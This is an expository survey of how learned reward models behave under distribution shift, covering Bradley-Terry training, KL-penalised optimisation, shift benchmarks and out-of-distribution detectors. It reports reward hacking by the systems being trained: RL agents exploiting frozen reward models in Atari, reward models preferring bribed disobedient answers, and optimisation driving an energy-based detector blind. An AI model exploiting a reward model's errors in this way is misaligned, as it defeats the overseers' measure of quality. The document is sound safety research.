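# Detecting when learned reward models extrapolate beyond their training distribution

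## What is a reward model, and when is it extrapolating?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much a person would like the response. It is trained on human comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Once the network fits enough of these choices, it can score responses that no rater has seen, and developers use it wherever asking a person each time would cost too much. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys three such uses: choosing among candidate answers, filtering machine-written training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

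Almost every response a reward model scores in practice is new, in that people never compared it with another response for the training data. But the model is extrapolating only when a response differs from the compared ones in ways that matter to the score, so that the human data no longer support that score. A response can score 2.3 whether the training data contain ten thousand similar comparisons or none, so the score alone does not reveal extrapolation. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still generalise poorly to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have proposed a range of detectors, which do not all detect the same thing.

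### How comparisons become a score

The method used today goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the dataset. With language models, raters compare responses to a prompt instead of clips.

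Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the one depends on the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward model $r$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance that the rater prefers $y_1$; a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training then adjusts the network so that the raters' actual choices become probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

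$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. A comparison on which the model gave the rater's choice 88% adds 0.13 to the loss. At 12% it adds 2.13.

Only differences between two scores for the same prompt appear in this formula. So take any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then

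$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + C(x) - r(x,y_l) - C(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

and the loss stays the same whatever $C$ is. Say the two answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and the two answers to another score −7 and −9. The comparisons would fit equally well with the numbers swapped between the prompts, and they hold no evidence that the first prompt got better answers.

Adding such a constant is harmless for training because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy (the language model whose responses the reward model scores) under the usual training objective. It does matter for detection, since a rule such as "send a person anything that scores below zero" would depend on constants that the data doesn't determine. For the same reason, a single score is not a probability that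 the response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

Subtracting one overall average from every score is common, but it does not remove the per-prompt constants $C(x)$. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. This sets $C(x)$ by convention, so the score shows how a response compares with others for the same prompt, but still not how good it is in absolute terms. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would provide real evidence about the constants, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against collecting them.

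### Best-of-N and training with a KL penalty

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N: sample N responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The alternative is to change the policy itself by reinforcement learning, so that it produces high-scoring responses in the first place. Developers almost always add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

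$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log-ratio between the probability the new policy gives a response and the probability the old policy gave it. It is 0 when the two policies are identical, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when every response the new policy gives is twice as likely as before. Best-of-N also shifts the output distribution. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ on the resulting KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for N = 16.

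Rafailov and colleagues give the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. They also write down the policy that solves the problem exactly,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a normalising factor. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the reference policy, and the exponential is the dangerous part. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy produces the overrated response $e^5 \approx 148$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.6, but then the policy also gains little from scores that are right.

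The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but does not correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues add that staying close to the reference policy may not keep the policy close to the human preference data, because the compared responses often come from a different model.

### Three ways to leave the training data

The prompts can change, as when a reward model trained on requests for summaries receives questions about tax law. The responses can also change while the prompts stay the same, for instance when a developer reuses an old reward model to grade a newer language model that writes longer answers or formats them differently. Both changes happen independently of the reward model's mistakes, and both reduce its accuracy.

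Training a policy on the reward model's score produces a different kind of shift, because the policy's responses move towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including responses it rates highly by mistake. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct label the same. In the standard procedure, all the comparisons are between responses from the initial policy. The best reward model for those responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, and the two typically coincide only at the first training step. More comparisons of the initial policy's responses do not help, because a network that cannot represent human preferences exactly sacrifices accuracy on responses that were rare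 in its data, and the later policy may produce those responses all the time.

Their correction needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model with each old comparison weighted by how much likelier the current policy $\pi^i$ is than the initial policy $\pi^1$ to produce that pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\, \pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\, \pi^1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In their summarisation and chatbot experiments, this gave better final policies than standard training. But the error bound they prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, and weights get large for responses the initial policy rarely produced. Reweighting only changes how much each existing comparison counts, so it adds no information about kinds of response that no rater compared.

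*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss the reward-model generalization gap, meaning the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the distribution of the optimised policy. An ordinary held-out test set cannot show this gap. For each of several tasks and model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seed. On a summarisation task, their validation accuracies had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet as reinforcement learning changed the policy, the models agreed less and less on how to rank its outputs. The models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the larger ones still agreed more on the training distribution than on the optimised policy's outputs.

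### Uncertainty, and how to score a detector

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the labels themselves. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the first response and 40 prefer the second, the right prediction is 60%, and adding raters would not move it closer to 0% or 100%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Two networks that fit the same comparisons equally well may predict 90% and 30% for a new pair. Their average is also 60%, but a few more relevant labels would resolve the disagreement. Extrapolation should show up as epistemic uncertainty, which a method cannot distinguish from aleatoric uncertainty if it uses only the final 60% prediction.

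Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model is 90% confident on 100 comparisons and gets 80 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, its ECE is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05. ECE depends on the data used to measure it, so a model may have a high ECE on unfamiliar comparisons even if its ECE is low on comparisons like those it trained on.

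Researchers commonly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses it in the standard way, to measure how well uncertainty scores separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as a positive. If a detector gives four responses alarm levels of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the positives are the unfamiliar responses, at 0.9 and 0.4, it orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly and its AUROC is 75%. If the positives are instead the responses that the reward model scored wrongly, and those are at 0.5 and 0.4, the same alarm levels order only two pairs correctly and the AUROC is 50%.

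### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong scores, and cases beyond the raters

The distinction between novelty and error is old in machine learning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats detecting the two as related problems and tests one signal, the classifier's top predicted probability, on both. That probability tended to be lower for both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, which makes it useful but also makes it easy to confuse the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more bluntly that many detectors test whether an input produces atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction, and that neither is the same as coming from a different distribution.

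Reward models add a complication that an image classifier mostly escapes, since their labels are opinions, and the raters may be unable to judge. Suppose raters without statistical training have compared thousands of one-paragraph summaries of health news. Four new summaries arrive:

| | Raters can judge it | Raters cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A paragraph that names the wrong hospital | A paragraph that turns "no significant difference between the drugs" into "the drugs work equally well" |
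| **Unfamiliar input** | An accurate summary set out as questions and answers | A summary, mostly in formulas, of a trial's statistical appendix |

Raters have penalized slips like the wrong hospital many times, so the score is probably sound. It can still be wrong if the network fits its training data badly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) reports that training loss in some games was 50% to 100% above the lowest value the labels allowed. An error detector should flag a case like that, but a novelty detector should not, because the input resembles the training data.

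The question-and-answer summary is an example of what most people mean by extrapolation. The reward model may score this unfamiliar summary correctly or incorrectly. Any rater can check the score in a minute, and developers can add the new label to the training data.

The drug trial is a much worse case. Failing to find a difference does not establish that the drugs are equal, but these raters always miss that and prefer the crisper claim that they are. The reward model has therefore learned, from plenty of data, to score that claim highly. The input is familiar, the raters agree with one another, both kinds of uncertainty are low, and the ECE looks excellent because it uses the raters' choices as ground truth. The score correctly predicts what the raters would choose but is wrong about the quality of the summary. Sending the case to another rater from the same pool would repeat the mistake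 and make it look as though a person had verified the score.

The appendix would probably trip a novelty detector, and rightly. But handing it to these raters gains nothing. It needs a statistician.

Ibarz and colleagues ran into the rater problem in practice. Their human raters made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. Such mistakes look like noise if they are random, but the raters also deviated from the games' scores in consistent ways that don't resemble noise. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not, and the agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The raters may have wanted something different from the games' designers, but a detector given only the comparisons cannot distinguish a different goal from a blind spot. Ibarz and colleagues also kept the 2017 rule of discarding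 any pair that a rater could not compare, so the training data had no record of where raters noticed the limits of their own judgement.

### The 2018 agenda and the frozen reward model

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda largely from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues wanted reward models to be accurate even on states the agent had never visited, so that it could seek good outcomes it had not tried and avoid bad ones without experiencing them first. They did not know of a principled way to achieve this, so they suggested either using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data to cover every relevant case. They acknowledged that handling OOD states reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide. They also pointed out that networks with the usual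 piecewise-linear activations extrapolate linearly far from their data, so an extreme input can receive an arbitrarily high or low reward.

The agenda separately addresses tasks that people cannot evaluate, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Its remedy is to train simpler agents to help the human judge. That division seems right, because deferring to a person only works if that person is competent to judge.

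As evidence that the danger was real, Leike and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In the normal procedure, the reward model and the game-playing agent trained together for 50 million steps, with 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. The experimenters then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did far worse, and the model's predicted reward kept climbing while the actual game score collapsed. Lasting failures of this kind appeared only with frozen reward models. When raters kept supplying new comparisons, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

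Most of the labels in that study came from a program that read the true game score, so raters' blind spots are an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones. A new agent learning from scratch may well reach screens that the earlier comparisons never covered, since those comparisons included less than 1% of the first agent's play. But Ibarz and colleagues also observe that the learned rewards were badly timed over short intervals and that an agent could exploit the timing, which might happen on ordinary screens. They did not run a novelty detector on the frozen model's inputs, so we don't know whether one would have flagged them.

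## How much worse do reward models judge when prompts or responses change?

In the Atari experiment with the frozen reward model, several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the collapse in game scores which change caused it. A controlled shift test changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. The experimenters also need to know how large the change is and have a label that is still correct afterwards.

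Suppose raters preferred summary A to summary B. If a good translator puts both into French, A is still the better summary, and a reward model that now scores B higher is wrong. If experimenters instead choose a more technical article and collect new summaries, the model's accuracy may fall just because the new summaries are harder to tell apart, so a drop wouldn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar text.

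### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under half a billion parameters. They first tested it on human comparisons of summaries similar to its training data. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and kept the raters' original labels.

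| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the model beat it by 22 points in English and by 16 when only the summaries were translated. Accuracy on translated summaries varied little by language, from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish. In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.7% to random word changes, but it is the average for translated summaries. The translation software may have caused some of the loss, since a clumsy translation can blur the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one.

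The lost accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence fell with it. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. That comes to about 87% on the English pairs and 86% with translated summaries, a drop of only 1 point, while accuracy dropped by almost 7. With translated prompts, average confidence comes to 81%, and ECE improved because confidence fell by more than accuracy did.

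The size of the shift caused by translation can't be adjusted, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could vary. Light scrambling of the summaries produced overconfidence, as translation had; the translation results looked most like scrambling at about 15%. Under heavy scrambling, confidence also fell quickly, and ECE ended up lower than on unaltered English. A plausible reason is that a lightly scrambled summary keeps most of the features that produce a high or low score, so the gap between two scores stays wide even when the wrong summary scores higher. Two heavily scrambled summaries are both nonsense and get similar scores. The predicted probability and the accuracy are then both close to 50%, so the reward model is well calibrated but useless for choosing between summaries.

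Heavy scrambling also makes the labels doubtful. At 75% scrambling, one of the paper's example prompts contains the words "hearing spherule thoughts waxflower about keratitis relationship". LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether raters would keep their original preference between two summaries scrambled this heavily. If raters would be equally likely to prefer either summary, no model could exceed 50% accuracy, and the fall from 72% would not be evidence of error. The results from heavy scrambling therefore show how the model's confidence changes, but not how much worse it judges.

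Changing the prompts did much less damage than changing the summaries. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. A summary's accuracy depends on the article, so a model that ranks two summaries almost as well without the article is probably judging how they read, rather than being robust to unfamiliar prompts. If so, it would also miss factual errors in summaries of familiar articles.

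### Training on one task and testing on another

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) changed the task itself, which translation keeps the same. For *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, they built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second. Some pairs go from one subject to another, such as from Python programming to US history. Others go from easy problems to hard ones, or from bad responses to good ones. Some test for a specific failure, such as preferring the answer that flatters the user.

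A reward model may score poorly on a new task because the task is too difficult for the network, so Clymer and colleagues also trained the same network on examples of the new task. They call the resulting accuracy the target-tuned capability. Their measure of transfer, elicitation, is the original model's accuracy on the new task divided by the target-tuned capability. If a reward model gets 60% on a new task but could have got 96% with the right training data, its elicitation is 62.5%, and the shortfall comes from poor transfer rather than a weak network. Most later tests lack this sensible control.

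LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, generalized well across many of the large shifts. Training on Python problems gave 87% elicitation on US history. The paper reports the accuracy as both 84% and 90%, but elicitation can't be lower than accuracy, so only 84% fits. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave about 75% on much harder ones.

The same kind of model failed badly on pairs designed to expose its mistakes. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. A model trained on US history scored 12% on a set in which the correct response is the unhelpful one. It reliably picked the wrong response, which is much worse than guessing, although the network could reach 100% with training on that set.

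Distance from the training data predicted these failures poorly. A history question differs from a Python exercise far more than an instruction that mentions $100 differs from other instructions. A better predictor was whether the correct response had low perplexity, meaning that the language model already gave it a high probability before any reward training. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of always choosing the lower-perplexity response correlated at 0.7 with the reward model's accuracy. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct labels on only 66%.

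Clymer and colleagues could not establish why. If reward models learn low perplexity as a shortcut, they should rely on it most after training on data where it works well, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Perhaps features common in pretraining text are easier to learn from a few hundred examples. Larger models did not remove the problem. As models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy improved on large shifts between tasks but not on the pairs designed to test specific failures, and the reward model's errors overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule.

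One pair of training and test sets comes close to changing only the role of length. The preferred response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing. Standard fine-tuning did no better on the test set than choosing by perplexity, and the model kept using length even when 10% of its training examples came from the test distribution. For a shift involving flattery, six such examples out of 650 changed the result dramatically. The other pairs change several things at once. Moving from programming to history, for example, changes the vocabulary, the response format and the kind of mistake. There is also no common scale for the size of the shifts.

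A student checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 94% of the labels on average. However, the student agreed with only 14 of 23 labels in a dataset where the task was to guess which Reddit comment got more upvotes.

Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult pairs from these 69 as a benchmark. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy on test data from the training distributions but barely beat the perplexity rule across the benchmark's shifts. It was also poorly calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.01 for random guessing. The best alternative they tried, which classifies responses using the average difference between the network's internal activations on good and bad examples, did no better than chance on 6 of the 15 pairs.

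The easy-to-hard pairs are the most relevant to cases that raters can't judge, because Clymer and colleagues define difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. Results varied a lot. Compared with choosing by perplexity, training on easy general instructions gave better results on hard ones, while training on easy code gave slightly worse results on hard code. Even the hard tasks had known answers, and Clymer and colleagues concede that a language model could do well on all of them by imitating human judgement, so success on them wouldn't guarantee success on tasks that no human can evaluate.

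### Paraphrases, typos and answer formats

Much smaller changes also cause errors. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters items from RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Its 28 kinds of change include extra spaces around punctuation, typos, paraphrases and renamed variables in code. Most apply equally to both responses, so the ranking should stay the same even if a change, such as putting ten quotation marks around each answer, fairly lowers both scores.

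They tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All ten lost accuracy, some fell below 50% on the more adversarial changes, and the large models were about as brittle as the small ones. Seven of the models output a plain score, and the one that was most accurate on the original inputs lost that rank under 18 of the 28 changes.

RewardBench's maths items show how a high benchmark score can mislead. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. Since the swap doesn't change which solution is correct, the drop suggests that part of the original score came from recognising the box, and that the model was worse at judging mathematics than the benchmark implied.

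Other changes are less certain to keep the label correct. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which rebuilt the benchmark to test another training method, warns that the more natural changes may not perfectly preserve meaning. The 28 changes also have no shared measure of size, so they can't be used to plot accuracy against distance, as random word changes can.

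Wu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in training. For each response $y$ with a human rating $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and penalised the reward model for scoring the two differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The table compares this training with the standard kind on original and altered items.

| RewardBench subset | Original items, standard training | Original items, with penalty | Altered items, standard training | Altered items, with penalty |
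|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On chat, the drop shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. About 3 points of that improvement came from the penalised model scoring lower on the original items, and the other 4 came from it scoring higher on the altered ones. On safety, the penalised model did worse on both the original and the altered items. Still, training on paraphrases helped against typos and misleading instructions, even though these look nothing like paraphrases. When each model was used to choose among 64 sampled responses, a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's choices to the standard model's in every setting tested.

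### New subjects, newer policies and harder items

Evidence on larger changes of subject and on responses from other policies is less well controlled. Liu and colleagues describe work by Zeng and colleagues on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The model was trained on mathematics and transferred to physics and chemistry, but did much worse on psychology and history. This seems to conflict with GENIES, which found good transfer from code to history, but checking every step of an argument is a different task from choosing between two answers. Neither experiment separates the effect of the new subject from the effects of other things that change with it.

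Another policy's responses may differ in style from those a reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues observe that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which the accuracy of implicit reward models fell by up to 7% on another policy's responses, more than that of ordinary reward models. Implicit reward models take the score from the probabilities of a policy trained directly on preferences.

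*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in reinforcement learning. When the reward model and the policy came from different model families, the trained policy could end up significantly worse, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. Unfamiliar responses are one possible explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because it measured the quality of the final policy, not the reward model's accuracy on that policy's responses.

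*RewardBench 2* is a harder test than the original RewardBench, but it does not isolate the effect of a distribution shift. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, with responses from 20 models. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of this drop is due to the format. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so chance accuracy is 25% instead of 50%. If a model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct response first in only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of items. Errors on the same item are surely correlated, so the true effect of the format is smaller than 17 points.

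Current reward models are weak at judging responses to precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on these instructions. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 37.5% on them. These results show that it is hard to check whether a response follows such instructions, but not whether the reward models fail because the instructions were rare in training.

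*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of the benchmark's items to develop written guidance for language-model judges, then tests the judges on the rest. Since both sets come from the same benchmark, a good result shows little about how well the judges would do when prompts or responses shift.

In comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, selecting answers with a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving a grade, gave higher final accuracy than selecting with a plain scorer built on the same base model. The advantage was 3 to 9 points on unfamiliar tasks and 2 to 8 points on familiar ones. Some researchers expect generative models to handle unfamiliar material better. These results suggest that they are better judges in general, but give little reason to think that a shift hurts them less.

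### Repairing a shift without new labels

If developers know what new material a reward model will judge, they can train for it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduced DIAL, which needs human comparisons only for the old material (the source), plus unlabelled examples of the new material (the target). DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, called the critic, and trains it to give source and target examples average values that are as far apart as possible, with a limit on how steeply its output can change. The difference between these averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that examples must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. DIAL also trains the underlying language model to shrink that distance by changing its internal representations, while the reward output learns from the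 source comparisons as usual.

Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound on the error $\epsilon_T$ on the target:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T),$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the error on the source, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change as its input changes. The bound assumes that a single true reward function applies to both, so it covers new inputs but not new standards of quality. It also takes the source labels as correct. If the raters made a consistent mistake on the source, a better match would carry it over to the target.

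The tests of DIAL used Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. For comparison, the last column shows the result of training on labelled target data, which DIAL does not use.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to noisy Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full set | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
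| Short essay fragments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the translation test, DIAL recovered all the lost accuracy. This test is the best controlled of the four, since the same Reddit answers appear in both languages. Accuracy was only about 66%, but predicting which Reddit answer people preferred is hard even with the right training data. The ten-example test doesn't really involve a shift, because source and target come from the same dataset.

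The essay test is closest to how developers would want to use such a method, which is to collect labels where judging is easy and apply the reward model where it is hard. The fragments are about 10 to 100 words long and the essays about 200 to 600. On the essays, DIAL closed only 14% of the gap. A simpler baseline that also trained the model to write the preferred responses did slightly better, at 0.562. People had scored all the essays, so even this test doesn't cover responses that raters can't judge.

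Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses drift away from those in the reward model's training comparisons. After each round of training, they sampled new responses and matched the reward model's representations to them. On a set of prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. Unlike the weights that Ackermann and colleagues use, the Wasserstein distance remains well defined even when the old and new responses don't overlap.

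But a small distance doesn't guarantee that the right things match. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a reward model that has to pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruit in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. The model could make the two sets of examples look alike overall and still have learned the rule "not fruit", which works on the source and fails on the target. Without labels for the target, neither the critic nor the source accuracy would reveal the mistake. DIAL also requires target examples before training starts, so the developers must already know that the shift is coming.

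## Can one reward model's own scores and activations reveal an unfamiliar input?

A deployed reward model also receives inputs that nobody planned for. Using its scores and layer activations to flag these inputs would add the least compute, because the model produces both anyway.

### The margin and the energy score

The simplest signal is the margin, $|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|$, which requires only the two scores. The sigmoid turns it into the reward model's Bradley-Terry confidence. A detector would flag an input when the margin is small. But when LeVine and colleagues translated the summaries, average confidence fell by only about 1 point, so a threshold would have trouble separating the translated summaries from the originals. A small margin can also be correct, since two equally good summaries should get similar scores.

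LeVine and colleagues therefore tried the energy score, which they borrowed from image classification:

$$E(x,y_1,y_2) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and training raises a class's logit for inputs that resemble its examples. If every logit is low, the input resembles none of the classes and its energy is high. In a reward model, the two responses take the place of the classes. Energy needs no more access than the margin does, which helps when developers don't release a reward model's training data or expose its inner layers.

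The table shows how well energy separated translated pairs from English ones. The last column gives the share of one group that is misclassified when the threshold correctly classifies 95% of the other.

| Translated part | AUROC | Error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

These numbers are well above chance but too low for a practical filter. Even when both parts are in another language, a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group misclassifies most of the other. On randomly scrambled text, energy worked better than the margin, and detection improved as the scrambling got heavier.

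Translated summaries were easier to detect than translated prompts, and they also reduced accuracy more. Both differences could arise because this reward model's score depends mostly on the summary, so translating the prompt changes neither the energy nor the ranking very much. That explanation is simpler than concluding that energy tracks how unreliable the score has become.

The formula gives two reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to other shifts. Both are inferences, which LeVine and colleagues did not test. The first involves the constant $C(x)$ that one can add to every score for a prompt without changing the training loss. Adding it changes the energy by exactly that amount:

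$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)+C(x)} + e^{r(x,y_2)+C(x)}\big) = E(x,y_1,y_2) - C(x).$$

In the earlier example, the answers that scored 3 and 1 have an energy of −3.1, and those that scored −7 and −9 have an energy of 6.9, so the second pair looks far less familiar for no reason that the data support. Writing $m$ for the margin and $\bar r$ for the average of the two scores makes the problem plainer:

$$E = -\bar r - \log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big).$$

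The only information energy adds to the margin comes from the average score, which includes $C(x)$. When LeVine and colleagues translated only the summaries, both groups had the same prompts and therefore the same constants, which could add noise but not bias. With translated prompts, the constants could move up or down, and AUROC was only 63%. Adding the same constant to all of a classifier's logits also leaves its predictions unchanged, yet energy is still a useful detector for classifiers. So training doesn't guarantee a meaningful energy score for a reward model, but the score may still be useful.

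The second and more serious reason is that a wrongly high score makes a response look familiar. Suppose a policy finds a response that the reward model wrongly scores at 12, next to an ordinary response at 1. The energy is −12, so the pair looks more familiar than almost anything in the training data. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, so the more they exploit an error, the lower the energy gets. An energy detector can catch strange responses that score badly, but both methods select against those responses.

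### Distance from known responses

Distances between activations avoid this problem, because a response can be far from the others whether its score is high or low. They require access to the reward model's hidden layers and a reference set of typical responses. If $s$ is the vector of activations for a new response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors in the reference set, the Mahalanobis distance is

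$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response that is 2 units from the mean on only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while one that is 2 units away on only the second has a squared distance of 16. If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, here with two degrees of freedom. Under that assumption, the chance of a distance at least that large is 61% in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

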